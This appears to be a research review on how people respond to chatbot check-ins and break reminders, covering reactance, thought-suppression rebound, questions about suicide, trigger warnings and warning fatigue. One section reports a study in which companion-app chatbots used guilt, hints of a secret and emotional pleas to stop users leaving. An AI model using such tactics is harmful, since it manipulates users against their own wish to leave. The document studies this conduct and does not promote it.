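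The direct style may have done poorly partly because the researchers told the model that it need not give reasons in that style, and not only because it was blunt. In the other two styles, the model could explain why a salad was a better idea. People also found direct advice less persuasive when it concerned society, and one objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". Users may likewise accept an assistant's remark about a long session more readily than one about their friendships.

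The main limitation is that the study measured what people intended to do in imaginary situations, such as giving up a burger or going to bed, and not what they actually did. In Krpan and Dolan's experiment, the gentle request also produced clearly higher intentions than the command, but no reliable difference in what people reported doing. The polite chatbot's advantage might likewise not carry over to behavior.

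### When users resent a message and keep talking

Companion apps provide a test with real conversations, although their messages urge users to stay rather than take a break. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, hints of a secret or similar pressure to keep the user from leaving. None of the replies on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used such pressure.

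The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five kinds of pressure to stay, chosen at random and using wording from the real apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read an exchange like this and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, from 0 to 100.

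| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure prolonged the conversation. Hinting at one more thing prolonged it most, mainly by making people curious, and did not make them more eager to quit. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation. Enjoyment did not explain the extra chatting after any of the replies.

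Anger did explain part of it. For each of the five kinds of pressure, anger was statistically linked to more messages and words, but not to more time. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as short bursts of protest. They read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing and found that 75% of the users repeated that they were leaving. After the arm-grabbing message, a third reacted with hostility, for instance "Are you threatening me?" Many others stayed polite, and some offered to come back later.

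Angry users who wanted to object, correct the companion or have the last word had to send another message to do so. In some conversations the companion kept pleading, which gave them more to answer. Resentment and continued use can therefore go together, although reactance theory would seem to predict that users whose freedom to leave was threatened would restore it by leaving at once. A company that tracked only messages would have counted these protests as engagement.

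A break reminder threatens the user's freedom to continue, so reactance and the wish to answer back would both encourage the user to keep chatting. The risk is greatest when the reminder is part of the model's reply, as with Claude's bedtime remarks, because the user can dispute it and the model will respond, which can't happen with a two-button pop-up.

This is still an inference, since the experiment included no message asking people to stop. Participants also rated their anger after the conversation, so some of it may have come from the later exchange rather than the first reply. Even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half, and an angry retort to a break reminder might add only seconds. It would matter more if users stayed angry and ignored later reminders, or left for an app that had none.

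### Do gentler messages work better?

One simple remedy is to tell people they may refuse. In the standard experiment, a stranger asks for something such as bus fare and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* summarises a 2013 meta-analysis by Carpenter, which covered 42 studies and more than 22,000 people. The phrase roughly doubled the chance that people would agree, though it worked less well when the request was not made face to face.

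Ten years later, *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on this. It pooled 52 experiments and again found a positive average effect, about d = 0.44. But Fillon and colleagues judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and the average effect in those was 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that only about 6% of such experiments would produce a significant result, compared with the 5% expected by chance if the phrase had no effect.

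The phrase may still have a small effect, and it is easy to include, but a company shouldn't expect it to double the number of people who take a break. A user who sees a "Keep chatting" button also already knows they can refuse, unlike someone being asked for money by a stranger.

Some evidence also supports giving a reason. *Don't touch that dial* describes an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings. When the message gave a transparent justification for the change, average anger fell from 1.77 to 1.49 and negative thoughts from 2.83 to 2.44. There was weaker evidence that the justification reduced the perceived threat to freedom. A reason may therefore make an interruption less annoying even if people feel just as restricted.

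Psychotherapists face a similar choice between steering clients and supporting them. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that patients prone to reactance did considerably better with less directive treatment (d = 0.79). This is the best reason to avoid a confrontational tone with such people, because the effect is on treatment outcomes and not just on feelings. But it doesn't show that directive therapy left them worse off than no therapy. Therapists also have weeks to learn what a client will tolerate, while a pop-up uses the same words for people who resent advice and people who want a firm push.

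One way to avoid this reaction is to let users choose whether to be coached. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer an optional mode in which the assistant can coach and challenge the user. It would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule them. Someone who has asked for a coach has less reason to feel that its advice threatens their freedom. The proposal is untested, and the mode, like self-set limits on phones, would mostly reach people who already want to change.

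### Rewriting a command

Consider a reminder that does almost everything wrong:

"You have been chatting for far too long. You must stop now and take a break."

A version that follows the theory might be:

"You have been chatting for two hours. It is easy to lose track of time. Would you like to stop here?"

Below it are three buttons: "Save and close", "Remind me in 20 minutes" and "Keep chatting".

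The "Keep chatting" button confirms the freedom users believe they have. The question replaces "must" and "now", the words that create the threat. Two changes are meant to reduce the anger and counter-arguing that make up reactance itself. The fact "two hours" replaces "far too long", a judgment that invites argument, and the sentence about losing track of time gives a reason. The 20-minute button addresses the last step, restoring freedom, by letting users assert control without arguing or rejecting the break altogether.

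The evidence on wording mostly concerns people's feelings and intentions rather than their behaviour. "Save and close" has better support as a way to change behaviour, because the option to cancel was the most effective part of the one sec app. OpenAI's pop-up is already mild, so it probably provokes little reactance, and softer wording would make little difference. Remarks that a model generates in conversation are riskier, because no one checks each one for controlling words such as "must" before the user reads it.

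## Ironic rebound, and whether naming a danger makes it worse

Reactance affects people who resist a message, but a message might also fail with people who accept it. A user who agrees that she thinks about her AI companion too much may try to stop, but well-known research suggests that trying not to think about something makes the thought more frequent. A related worry is that mentioning a danger, such as suicide, could introduce the idea to someone who may not have had it in mind.

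### The white bear

*Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) reported an experiment with 34 students at Trinity University in Texas. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and said aloud whatever came to mind. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they thought of one, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

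Even while trying to avoid thinking of the bear, the students mentioned it or rang the bell more than once a minute on average. More surprisingly, when asked to think of the bear for five minutes, students who had first suppressed the thought mentioned it or rang the bell about 22 times, compared with 16 times for students who began by thinking of it. This first group's rate also rose over the five minutes, whereas the rate fell in every other period.

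Wegner and colleagues suggested that a person trying not to think of a bear turns to one thing after another, such as the light switch. Each of these things becomes linked to the bear and can later serve as a reminder of it, so a single distraction should leave fewer reminders. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group of students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. These students later signalled thoughts of the bear 21 times, compared with 34 times for students who had suppressed the thought without the car and 15 for students who had not suppressed it first. The analysis included only 49 students, with 15 to 17 in each group, so the numbers are rough.

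In both experiments, the extra thoughts appeared when the students were trying to think of the bear. The results suggest that suppressing a thought makes it easier to return to, which is less alarming than if suppression made the thought return involuntarily.

Wegner's fuller theory, set out in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), holds that trying to control one's thoughts starts two processes. An operating process makes an effort to find other things to think about. A monitoring process automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, so it must stay alert to that thought. Normally the operating process is stronger and suppression works. But mental load, such as stress, hurry or distraction, weakens the operating process while the monitor keeps running, so the person becomes more sensitive to the thought they want to avoid.

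The theory therefore predicts a surge in the unwanted thoughts during suppression if the person is under mental load, and a rebound afterwards with or without that load. The user with the AI companion would think about it more on the stressful evening when she is trying not to, and more after she gives up trying.

### How large the effects are

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street's 2001 meta-analysis, also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a "small to moderate" rebound. Its size depended on the thought and on how researchers measured the rebound. People with clinical diagnoses did not have a larger rebound than others, though only a few studies included them.

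*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies and separated those that imposed a mental load, such as memorising a string of digits. In the table, a positive number means that people who suppressed a thought had it more often, or more readily in mind, than people told to concentrate on it.

| When researchers measured the thought | Comparisons | d (95% interval) |
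|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without mental load | 35 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) |
| During suppression, with mental load | 7 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) |
| After suppression | 41 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) |

The rebound of 0.19 is small and may not exist. When Wang and colleagues corrected for small-study effects, the estimate fell to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They caution that this correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Most of the studies measured the rebound for only a few minutes, so it is unknown whether it would last an evening.

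Other psychologists are more sceptical. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, observes that psychologists accept the rebound as fact although the results are "highly inconsistent" and depend heavily on how experiments are run. Niczyporuk (2025), in the review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that 46% of the comparisons in Wang and colleagues' data went in the opposite direction, and concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects of suppression in healthy people.

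The surge under mental load remains after correcting for bias, but it comes from only seven comparisons with 355 people. In five of these, researchers inferred the thought from indirect signs, such as people taking longer to name the colour of a printed word when they are trying not to think about its meaning, apparently because the meaning distracts them. All five showed a surge. In the other two, researchers asked people how often they had the thought, and both times the people suppressing it reported it less often than those concentrating on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that people under-report thoughts they have been told to avoid. Alternatively, mental load may make a suppressed word easier to bring to mind without making people consciously think of it more.

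The difference between studies with and without load may therefore come partly from how they measured the thought, because nearly all the studies without load relied on people's own reports. The only study without load that measured the thought indirectly during suppression also found a surge (d = 0.99, 29 participants).

All these figures have a further limitation for anyone judging a check-in. They compare people told to suppress a thought with people told to concentrate on it, whereas the question for a check-in is what would have happened without any instruction. Let S be how often people have the thought when told to suppress it, C how often they have it when told to concentrate on it, and N how often they have it when told nothing. Then

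S − N = (S − C) + (C − N).

Wang and colleagues estimate that S − C is −1.38 without mental load. Concentrating on a thought presumably makes it more frequent, so C − N is positive. If C − N were 1.0, the instruction to suppress would lower the thought's frequency by 0.38, and if it were 1.5, the instruction would raise it by 0.12. Wang and colleagues left out experiments in which the comparison group could think about anything, to test Wegner's theory in its original form.

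N also depends on the person. Hardly anyone in a laboratory is thinking about white bears until a researcher mentions them, so almost any instruction about bears will make people think about them more. A user who has just spent three hours with a companion is already thinking about it, so mentioning it adds little.

Reactance may also explain some of these results, since a person told not to think of something may feel an urge to do so. Wegner and colleagues rejected this explanation in 1987. They argued that an order to think of the bear restricts freedom as much as an order not to, so it should have produced an equally strong reaction against thinking of it, and it did not. But *Taming the white bear* reports that people suppress thoughts more successfully when they face less of the pressure that could provoke reactance. If so, a gently worded suggestion to put something out of mind would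 carry less risk than these experiments imply.

### Smokers who tried not to think about smoking

A thought that returns for a few minutes does little harm unless it changes what people do. In one experiment, people who spent five minutes suppressing thoughts of chocolate ate more of it afterwards than people who had not. *I suppress therefore I smoke* (Erskine, Georgiou and Kvavilashvili, 2010) later tested whether something similar happens with a habit over weeks.

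The researchers recruited people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no plans to quit, and 85 of them were in the final analysis. Every evening for three weeks, the smokers recorded in a diary how many cigarettes they had smoked and how stressed they felt. In the second week, the researchers asked one randomly chosen group to try not to think about smoking and another to think about it as often as they could. The rest only kept their diaries. The researchers told all the groups to smoke as they normally would.

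The suppressors smoked less than both other groups in the second week and more than both in the third, after they had stopped suppressing. They also felt more stressed while suppressing, but the most stressed smokers were not the ones whose smoking increased most. Erskine and colleagues point out that this sequence could mislead someone trying to quit, because suppression seems to work at first and the person has no reason to connect it with the later increase in smoking.

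This study is more relevant to check-ins than the bear experiments are, because it measured behaviour in ordinary life and included a group given no instructions about their thoughts. It provides some evidence that suppression can backfire in the week after it ends. But over the second and third weeks combined, the three groups did not differ in how much they smoked. The suppressors appear to have postponed some cigarettes, much as the British casino's hour-long lockout probably moved some gambling to the next day. The study ended after the third week, so we don't know whether the increase continued and caused net harm, or faded.

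The differences were also modest. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2010), one of the researchers conceded they "may seem small", but argued that they matter because habitual smokers are so consistent from week to week. The smokers knew which instruction they had received and counted their own cigarettes. Some may have taken the request not to think about smoking as a hint to smoke less, then made up for it after the week ended. That would produce the same pattern without any automatic monitor.

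Erskine and colleagues also found that smokers who habitually suppress thoughts had tried to quit slightly more often (r = 0.22), which they interpret as a link between suppression and failure to quit. But the causation could just as easily run the other way, since people who keep trying to quit have more reason to push away thoughts of cigarettes.

### Training people to suppress their fears

The strongest evidence against a dangerous rebound comes from Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they trained 120 adults in 16 countries by video call. Each person first listed future events that they feared, hoped for or felt neutral about, and chose a cue word for each event.

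In the training, a cue word appeared for four seconds. If it was red, the person had to recognise the event it stood for and then block any thought or image of it. Over three days, each person blocked each event they were given to suppress 36 times. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events. They left some of each person's events out of the training so they could compare suppressed fears with fears that the same person had not suppressed.

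Immediately after the training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of the others, and the suppressed events had also lost more vividness. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears found those fears more vivid than before, while five found their unsuppressed fears more vivid. Fifteen felt more anxious about their suppressed fears, and the same number felt more anxious about their unsuppressed ones. A rebound would have made these numbers higher for suppressed fears. People who were more anxious or depressed at the start were no more likely to experience a rebound.

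Three months later, suppressed fears were no longer harder to recall or less vivid than unsuppressed ones. However, both kinds were still less vivid than before the training, and there was still no rebound. Participants had reported less anxiety and depression after the training, and the improvement in depression lasted the three months.

The difference between the tasks may explain why this result is so unlike Wegner's. A student avoiding the white bear has to keep the thought away for five minutes with nothing to respond to, and can only check whether they are succeeding by remembering what to avoid. In Mamat and Anderson's task, a reminder appears and the person blocks one specific memory for four seconds. Mamat and Anderson's instruction is also more specific. As *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out, a person told to "try not to think" of something can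 block all thoughts, substitute another one, repeat a tune in their head or daydream. These methods take different amounts of effort and may not work equally well.

The two kinds of experiment also measured different things. Wegner counted how often a thought came up, while Mamat and Anderson tested how well and how vividly people could recall an event. A fear could become vaguer and still come to mind just as often, so both sets of results could be correct.

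Many other experiments have used tasks like Mamat and Anderson's, usually with pairs of words. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a forgetting effect of 0.28 in healthy people, which publication bias may have inflated. The effect was smaller in people with anxiety or depression, so distressed users may not be able to push thoughts away as easily as other people. In Mamat and Anderson's trial, however, the most anxious people gained the most.

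For someone trying to use a companion app less, the cue-word task is arguably the more realistic of the two, because an icon or notification brings the companion to mind and the person either follows the thought or drops it. The trial is good evidence that suppression need not be harmful. But its participants had three days of supervised practice, which is very different from reading one sentence from a chatbot, so it provides almost no evidence that telling a user to stop thinking about something would help.

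### Which check-ins call for suppression

Wegner's theory applies only when a person tries to suppress a thought, which most check-ins don't require. A user who sees "is this a good time for a break?" can close the window and keep thinking about the conversation. The students who craved blackjack after a forced break were not suppressing a thought either, since nobody had told them to stop thinking about the game.

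| Message | What the user has to do | Does the theory apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Try not to think about your companion tonight" | Keep a thought out of mind | Yes |
| "Is this a good time for a break?" | Decide whether to stop an activity | No |
| "You are talking to an AI" | Take in a fact | No |
| "You could ring your sister instead" | Turn to one particular alternative | No, and the alternative might serve as a single distraction |
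| "Get some sleep" | Go to bed | Only if the user then struggles to fall asleep |

The last of these resembles an experiment described in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009). Researchers urged people to fall asleep as quickly as possible while Sousa's marches played, and they had particular trouble sleeping. Claude's bedtime remarks suggest going to bed rather than order anyone to fall asleep fast, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the remarks to keep people awake. It would be more relevant if a user lying awake with a phone received increasingly urgent messages about the need for sleep.

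None of the interface messages described so far, from OpenAI's pop-up to the notices that American and Chinese law require, tells users to suppress a thought. The model's own remarks are harder to predict, and a chatbot might well tell someone who keeps returning to a breakup at two in the morning to "try not to dwell on it tonight". That person is likely to be tired and upset, and the theory predicts that suppressed thoughts surge under those conditions. Wegner describes an experiment in which people who had tried not to think about a former partner were more physically aroused than others when they were later allowed to think about the relationship, but he notes that ironic effects are often small.

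A user can also respond to a harmless reminder by trying not to think about the companion at all, which is a form of suppression. It is unknown how many people respond to break reminders this way. If many do, the smoking study suggests that their use might fall at first and rise the following week. A company that measured use only right after the reminder would then record it as a success.

The red Volkswagen result suggests giving people something specific to turn to as a precaution. "You could ring your sister" should leave fewer reminders of the companion than a vague instruction to think about something else. The evidence is one group of 17 students imagining a car, but the suggestion is easy to make, and calling a sister may be worthwhile anyway.

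### Asking about suicidal thoughts

A message might also do harm just by mentioning a problem. The most serious worry is that asking someone about suicide could put the idea into their head. If it did, a chatbot would have to avoid the question, and every false alarm from a classifier would carry a grave risk.

Research does not support the fear that naming a danger makes it worse. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* summarises a meta-analysis which found that assessing people's suicidal thoughts had no significant effect on those thoughts or on distress afterwards. Another meta-analysis found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts, and in the likelihood of acting on them, after exposure to suicide-related content in research.

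The available evidence on people at higher risk is also reassuring. In a study by Bender and colleagues, described in the same paper, these people scored lower on an indirect measure of suicidality after an assessment. According to the paper, however, most laboratory procedures have been of low to moderate intensity, so their safety does not guarantee that more intense or immersive material would be safe.

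A plain question from a chatbot is not intense, which is a reason to think the finding carries over. But research participants know they have joined a study and usually expect personal questions, whereas a chatbot's question may interrupt a request for help with a short story. The writer might find it intrusive or even insulting. That would be a side effect, but nothing in this research suggests that the question would make the writer suicidal.

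The studies therefore remove one objection to asking, but they do not show that a chatbot's question does any good. Much of any benefit presumably depends on what happens after the person answers, including whether a crisis referral leads to help.

### Trigger warnings

A trigger warning tells people that what they are about to see or read may upset them, so that they can prepare for it or avoid it. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) cites recent meta-analytic evidence, which indicates that the warnings increase people's negative feelings while they wait for the material but don't affect how upset they are by it, whether they avoid it or how well they understand it.

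Individual studies mostly agree. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* describes six experiments in which Sanson and colleagues found that warnings had no meaningful effect on negative mood, intrusive thoughts or avoidance. The wording of the warning may not matter much either. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a study in which 123 students read a passage about an assault after seeing a positive, negative or neutral warning. Whichever warning they saw, their distress was highest right after reading and lower two days and two weeks later. But because every student saw a warning, the study can't show how distressed they would have been without one.

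Popularity is a poor guide to whether trigger warnings work. The German students Sevincer and colleagues surveyed were fairly positive about the warnings and wanted people to use them, but their beliefs about the effects did not match the evidence well.

Studies of suicide questions and studies of trigger warnings measured distress at different times, which may help explain why a question about suicide causes no detectable distress while a mild notice about a reading assignment does. The extra distress from a trigger warning occurs before the material appears, because the person expects something unpleasant. A question about suicidal thoughts concerns how the person already feels, so it gives them nothing to anticipate. Researchers also measured its effect after the assessment, when any nervousness about being asked would have had time to pass.

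Asking about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts, and trigger warnings do not make upsetting material more upsetting. Neither result supports the general idea that mentioning a harm produces it. Trigger warnings do make people uneasy while they wait for the material, so they slightly increase distress if it is counted from the moment of the warning rather than only as a reaction to the material.

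A check-in that mentions a danger can resemble either a question about suicide or a trigger warning. "Have you been having thoughts of ending your life?" is a question about the present, and the suicide research applies to it fairly directly. "Long conversations with an AI can make people lonelier" warns of future harm, as a trigger warning does, and might make a user uneasy without protecting them. The comparison with trigger warnings is loose, because they concern something minutes away, while loneliness would develop over months and the user could still do something about it.

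Other check-ins neither ask a question nor give a warning. When Claude treated Mary Vale's companion persona as a possible delusion, it made a claim about her state of mind, which she could believe, dispute or resent. Studies of questions and warnings cannot show how people respond to such a claim. A company worried about dependence could instead ask, "Are you relying on these conversations more than you'd like?" That wording is closer to the questions researchers have found safe, but no one has tested whether it would reduce dependence.

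## Habituation and warning fatigue

Check-ins may become less effective with repetition. New York's notice appears every three hours and China's every two, so someone who talks to an AI companion for much of each day could see hundreds in a year. Habituation would make these users respond less over time, and many would eventually dismiss the notices without reading them.

### Why people stop responding

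In habituation, the response to a repeated stimulus shrinks and then levels off. People who live beside a railway, for example, can still hear the trains but rarely notice them. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response shrinks faster when the repetitions come close together, and it recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while. Habituation can also spread to similar stimuli, which psychologists call generalization. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes any decline due to fatigue of the senses or muscles.

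*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation is sometimes specific to the context in which it developed. A user who no longer notices a reminder on her phone might therefore notice it again on a laptop.

People also ignore messages for reasons other than habituation. They may have learned that a warning is usually false, or they may read it and decide that it doesn't apply to them. The company records the same click on "Keep chatting" in every case, but the remedies differ. A redesigned pop-up might get the attention of people who had stopped noticing the old one. It would do little for people who expect a false alarm, because they need a more accurate trigger, and people who considered the message and rejected it may be right. "Warning fatigue" is a looser term for dismissing warnings unread after seeing many of them, and it can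 involve both habituation and the expectation of a false alarm.

### How responses to security warnings decline

The best evidence on repetition comes from computer security. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and others scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual-processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

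*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) extended this to a working week. For five days, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner, rating how severe various warnings were while a camera tracked their eyes. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied, for instance by turning red or jiggling. Brain activity fell as the warnings repeated, and so did the average number of points where people's eyes paused on each image, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Both measures fell more slowly for the warnings that varied.

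Attention partly recovered overnight. In the statistical model, people's eyes paused at about 0.76 fewer points on the fourth showing of a warning than on the first that day. By the next day they had regained 0.37 of those points, or about half the drop.

People who pay less attention to a warning may still obey it, since they may recognise it at a glance. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the researchers' own app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Students saw fewer than five of these lists a day on average, and about a third of the lists contained a dangerous permission.

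The researchers randomly assigned students to lists that always looked the same or lists whose appearance changed. Both groups rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging lists rejected 55%, and those with the changing lists rejected 76%. These figures cover the 102 students who took part for at least seven days, out of 134 who began.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. This could explain the fall of 11 percentage points among students whose lists kept changing. But it was equally true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. That gap is good evidence of habituation.

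A company could vary the look of its break reminders in the same way, but the benefit would probably be smaller. The students knew which apps to reject and had agreed to do it, so they mainly needed to notice the permission. A chatbot user can notice a break reminder and still not want a break. The permissions also differed from one list to the next, so students had a reason to keep reading, but a reminder with fixed wording contains nothing new after the first time.

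Habituation to one kind of message can also weaken the response to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger the more the two looked alike. The paper attributes it to generalization, not fatigue.

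A 2025 paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, confirmed the effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. The effect can occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. Making the warning look different, or requiring a different action to respond to it, reduced the effect.

### Browser warnings that people obeyed

Some warnings remain useful despite repetition. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to users who shared their data. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore such warnings. The table shows how often users clicked through to the site anyway.

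| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Accuracy may explain much of the difference between the first two warnings and the third. The first two rely on a list of dangerous sites that produces hardly any false alarms. The third can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but it also appears when the site's owner has misconfigured the server. Users who have seen many false alarms have good reason to expect another.

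Chrome users ignored the third warning twice as often as Firefox users, and accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. The repetition may have caused warning fatigue, but it also changed how many ignored warnings were counted. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. The same behaviour counts as ignoring one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Chrome also blocked access when this error occurred on certain important sites, where people might have been most likely to obey a warning. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

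Making a warning harder to dismiss seems to have mattered less. Chrome users had to click twice to get past warnings about harmful and fake sites, while Firefox users had to click only once, yet Chrome users got past them more often. Perhaps an extra click doesn't make people reconsider once they've decided.

Comparing Chrome's warnings for different errors gives better evidence of fatigue. The most common identity error made up 56% of these warnings, and users ignored it 82% of the time. They ignored expired certificates, the least common of the three main errors, 57% of the time. They also dismissed the most common error faster. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt interpret the speed as a sign of warning fatigue. However, the most common error may also be the one most often harmless on the sites people visit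 regularly, in which case dismissing it quickly could be sensible.

Google now limits how often Chrome shows a new security warning. In *HTTPS by default* (2025), Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced that Chrome would ask for permission before opening any public site over an unencrypted connection. Warning users at every visit would have been disruptive, so Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites they visit regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Thompson and colleagues don't report how many people chose not to continue to the site.

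In October 2026, Google switched on a warning for all Chrome users that appears before an insecure HTTP connection. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) write in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome's existing "Not Secure" label can go unnoticed and appears only after the user's data has been exposed. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that Google expects most users never to see the new warning.

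Unlike these warnings, a check-in triggered by a timer probably reaches mostly people who have no problem for it to solve. The browser warnings that people obeyed also identified a specific danger just before it arose, which a timer can't do. The low click-through rates on warnings about harmful sites are therefore no reason to expect people to obey break reminders as often.

### Doctors and drug alerts

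Medical software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a 2006 review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many overrides are justified, for example because the doctor knows something that isn't in the patient's record, so these figures don't show how often doctors miss a real danger.

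Ancker and colleagues examined 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City received between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they averaged per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

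If the first of these relationships is causal, adding a reminder could reduce the total number that clinicians act on. For example, if clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them (0.60 per visit), those who get four would accept 14% (0.56 per visit). But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not randomly vary the number of reminders. Clinicians with more reminders may have had more complicated patients, and the statistical adjustment for this was imperfect. The result also doesn't mean that acceptance falls by 30% from one reminder to the next within a visit.

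Ancker and colleagues found no clear evidence of habituation to individual reminders. Of the six new reminders they tracked, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Acceptance probably fell because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In an experiment they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

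Generalization could reconcile these results. The typical clinician in New York received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one in the same format may have got little attention even on its first day. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden a decline, but they favour the explanation that clinicians have trouble picking out useful alerts from many uninformative ones.

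Some of the overrides look like considered decisions. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder about a patient overrode 88% of the repeats, while those who had accepted the first overrode 52%. A consistent view of what the patient needs could explain this difference, which repetition alone wouldn't produce. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant explained why they dismissed an alert when opening a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Users may respond the same way to a break reminder in the middle of a task.

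Hospitals have not solved warning fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff who got many false alarms began to ignore alarms in general, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and some staff deliberately switched alarms off. Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that remedies such as ranking alerts by severity have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies.

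Chatbot users see far fewer check-ins than doctors see alerts, so they should have milder warning fatigue. But unlike doctors, they have no professional duty to read the messages, and no one else's safety depends on whether they do.

### How many repeated notices people read

A simple model shows why sending more notices may achieve little. Suppose that 60% of users read the first notice, and that each later notice gets 70% as many readers as the one before. These numbers are illustrative, and the 70% has nothing to do with Ancker and colleagues' result. The expected number of notices that a user reads is then

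0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7² + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.7) = 2.

On average, a user will read no more than two notices, however many the company sends: 1.66 of the first five, 0.28 of the next five, and less than 0.06 of all the rest.

If the chance of reading a notice is p, that notice adds p to the expected number of readings and lowers the chance of reading the next one by 0.3p. Each expected reading therefore lowers the chance by 0.3. Because the chance starts at 0.6, the expected number of readings can't exceed two, no matter how many notices the user gets.

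Consider someone who chats for just over six hours every day without a break. A three-hour interval produces two notices a day, or 14 a week, and a two-hour interval produces 21. The expected number of readings in the first week is

2 × (1 − 0.7¹⁴) ≈ 1.99 with the three-hour interval

2 × (1 − 0.7²¹) ≈ 2.00 with the two-hour interval.

The seven additional notices add about a hundredth of a reading. After that week, neither schedule produces any more readings worth counting.

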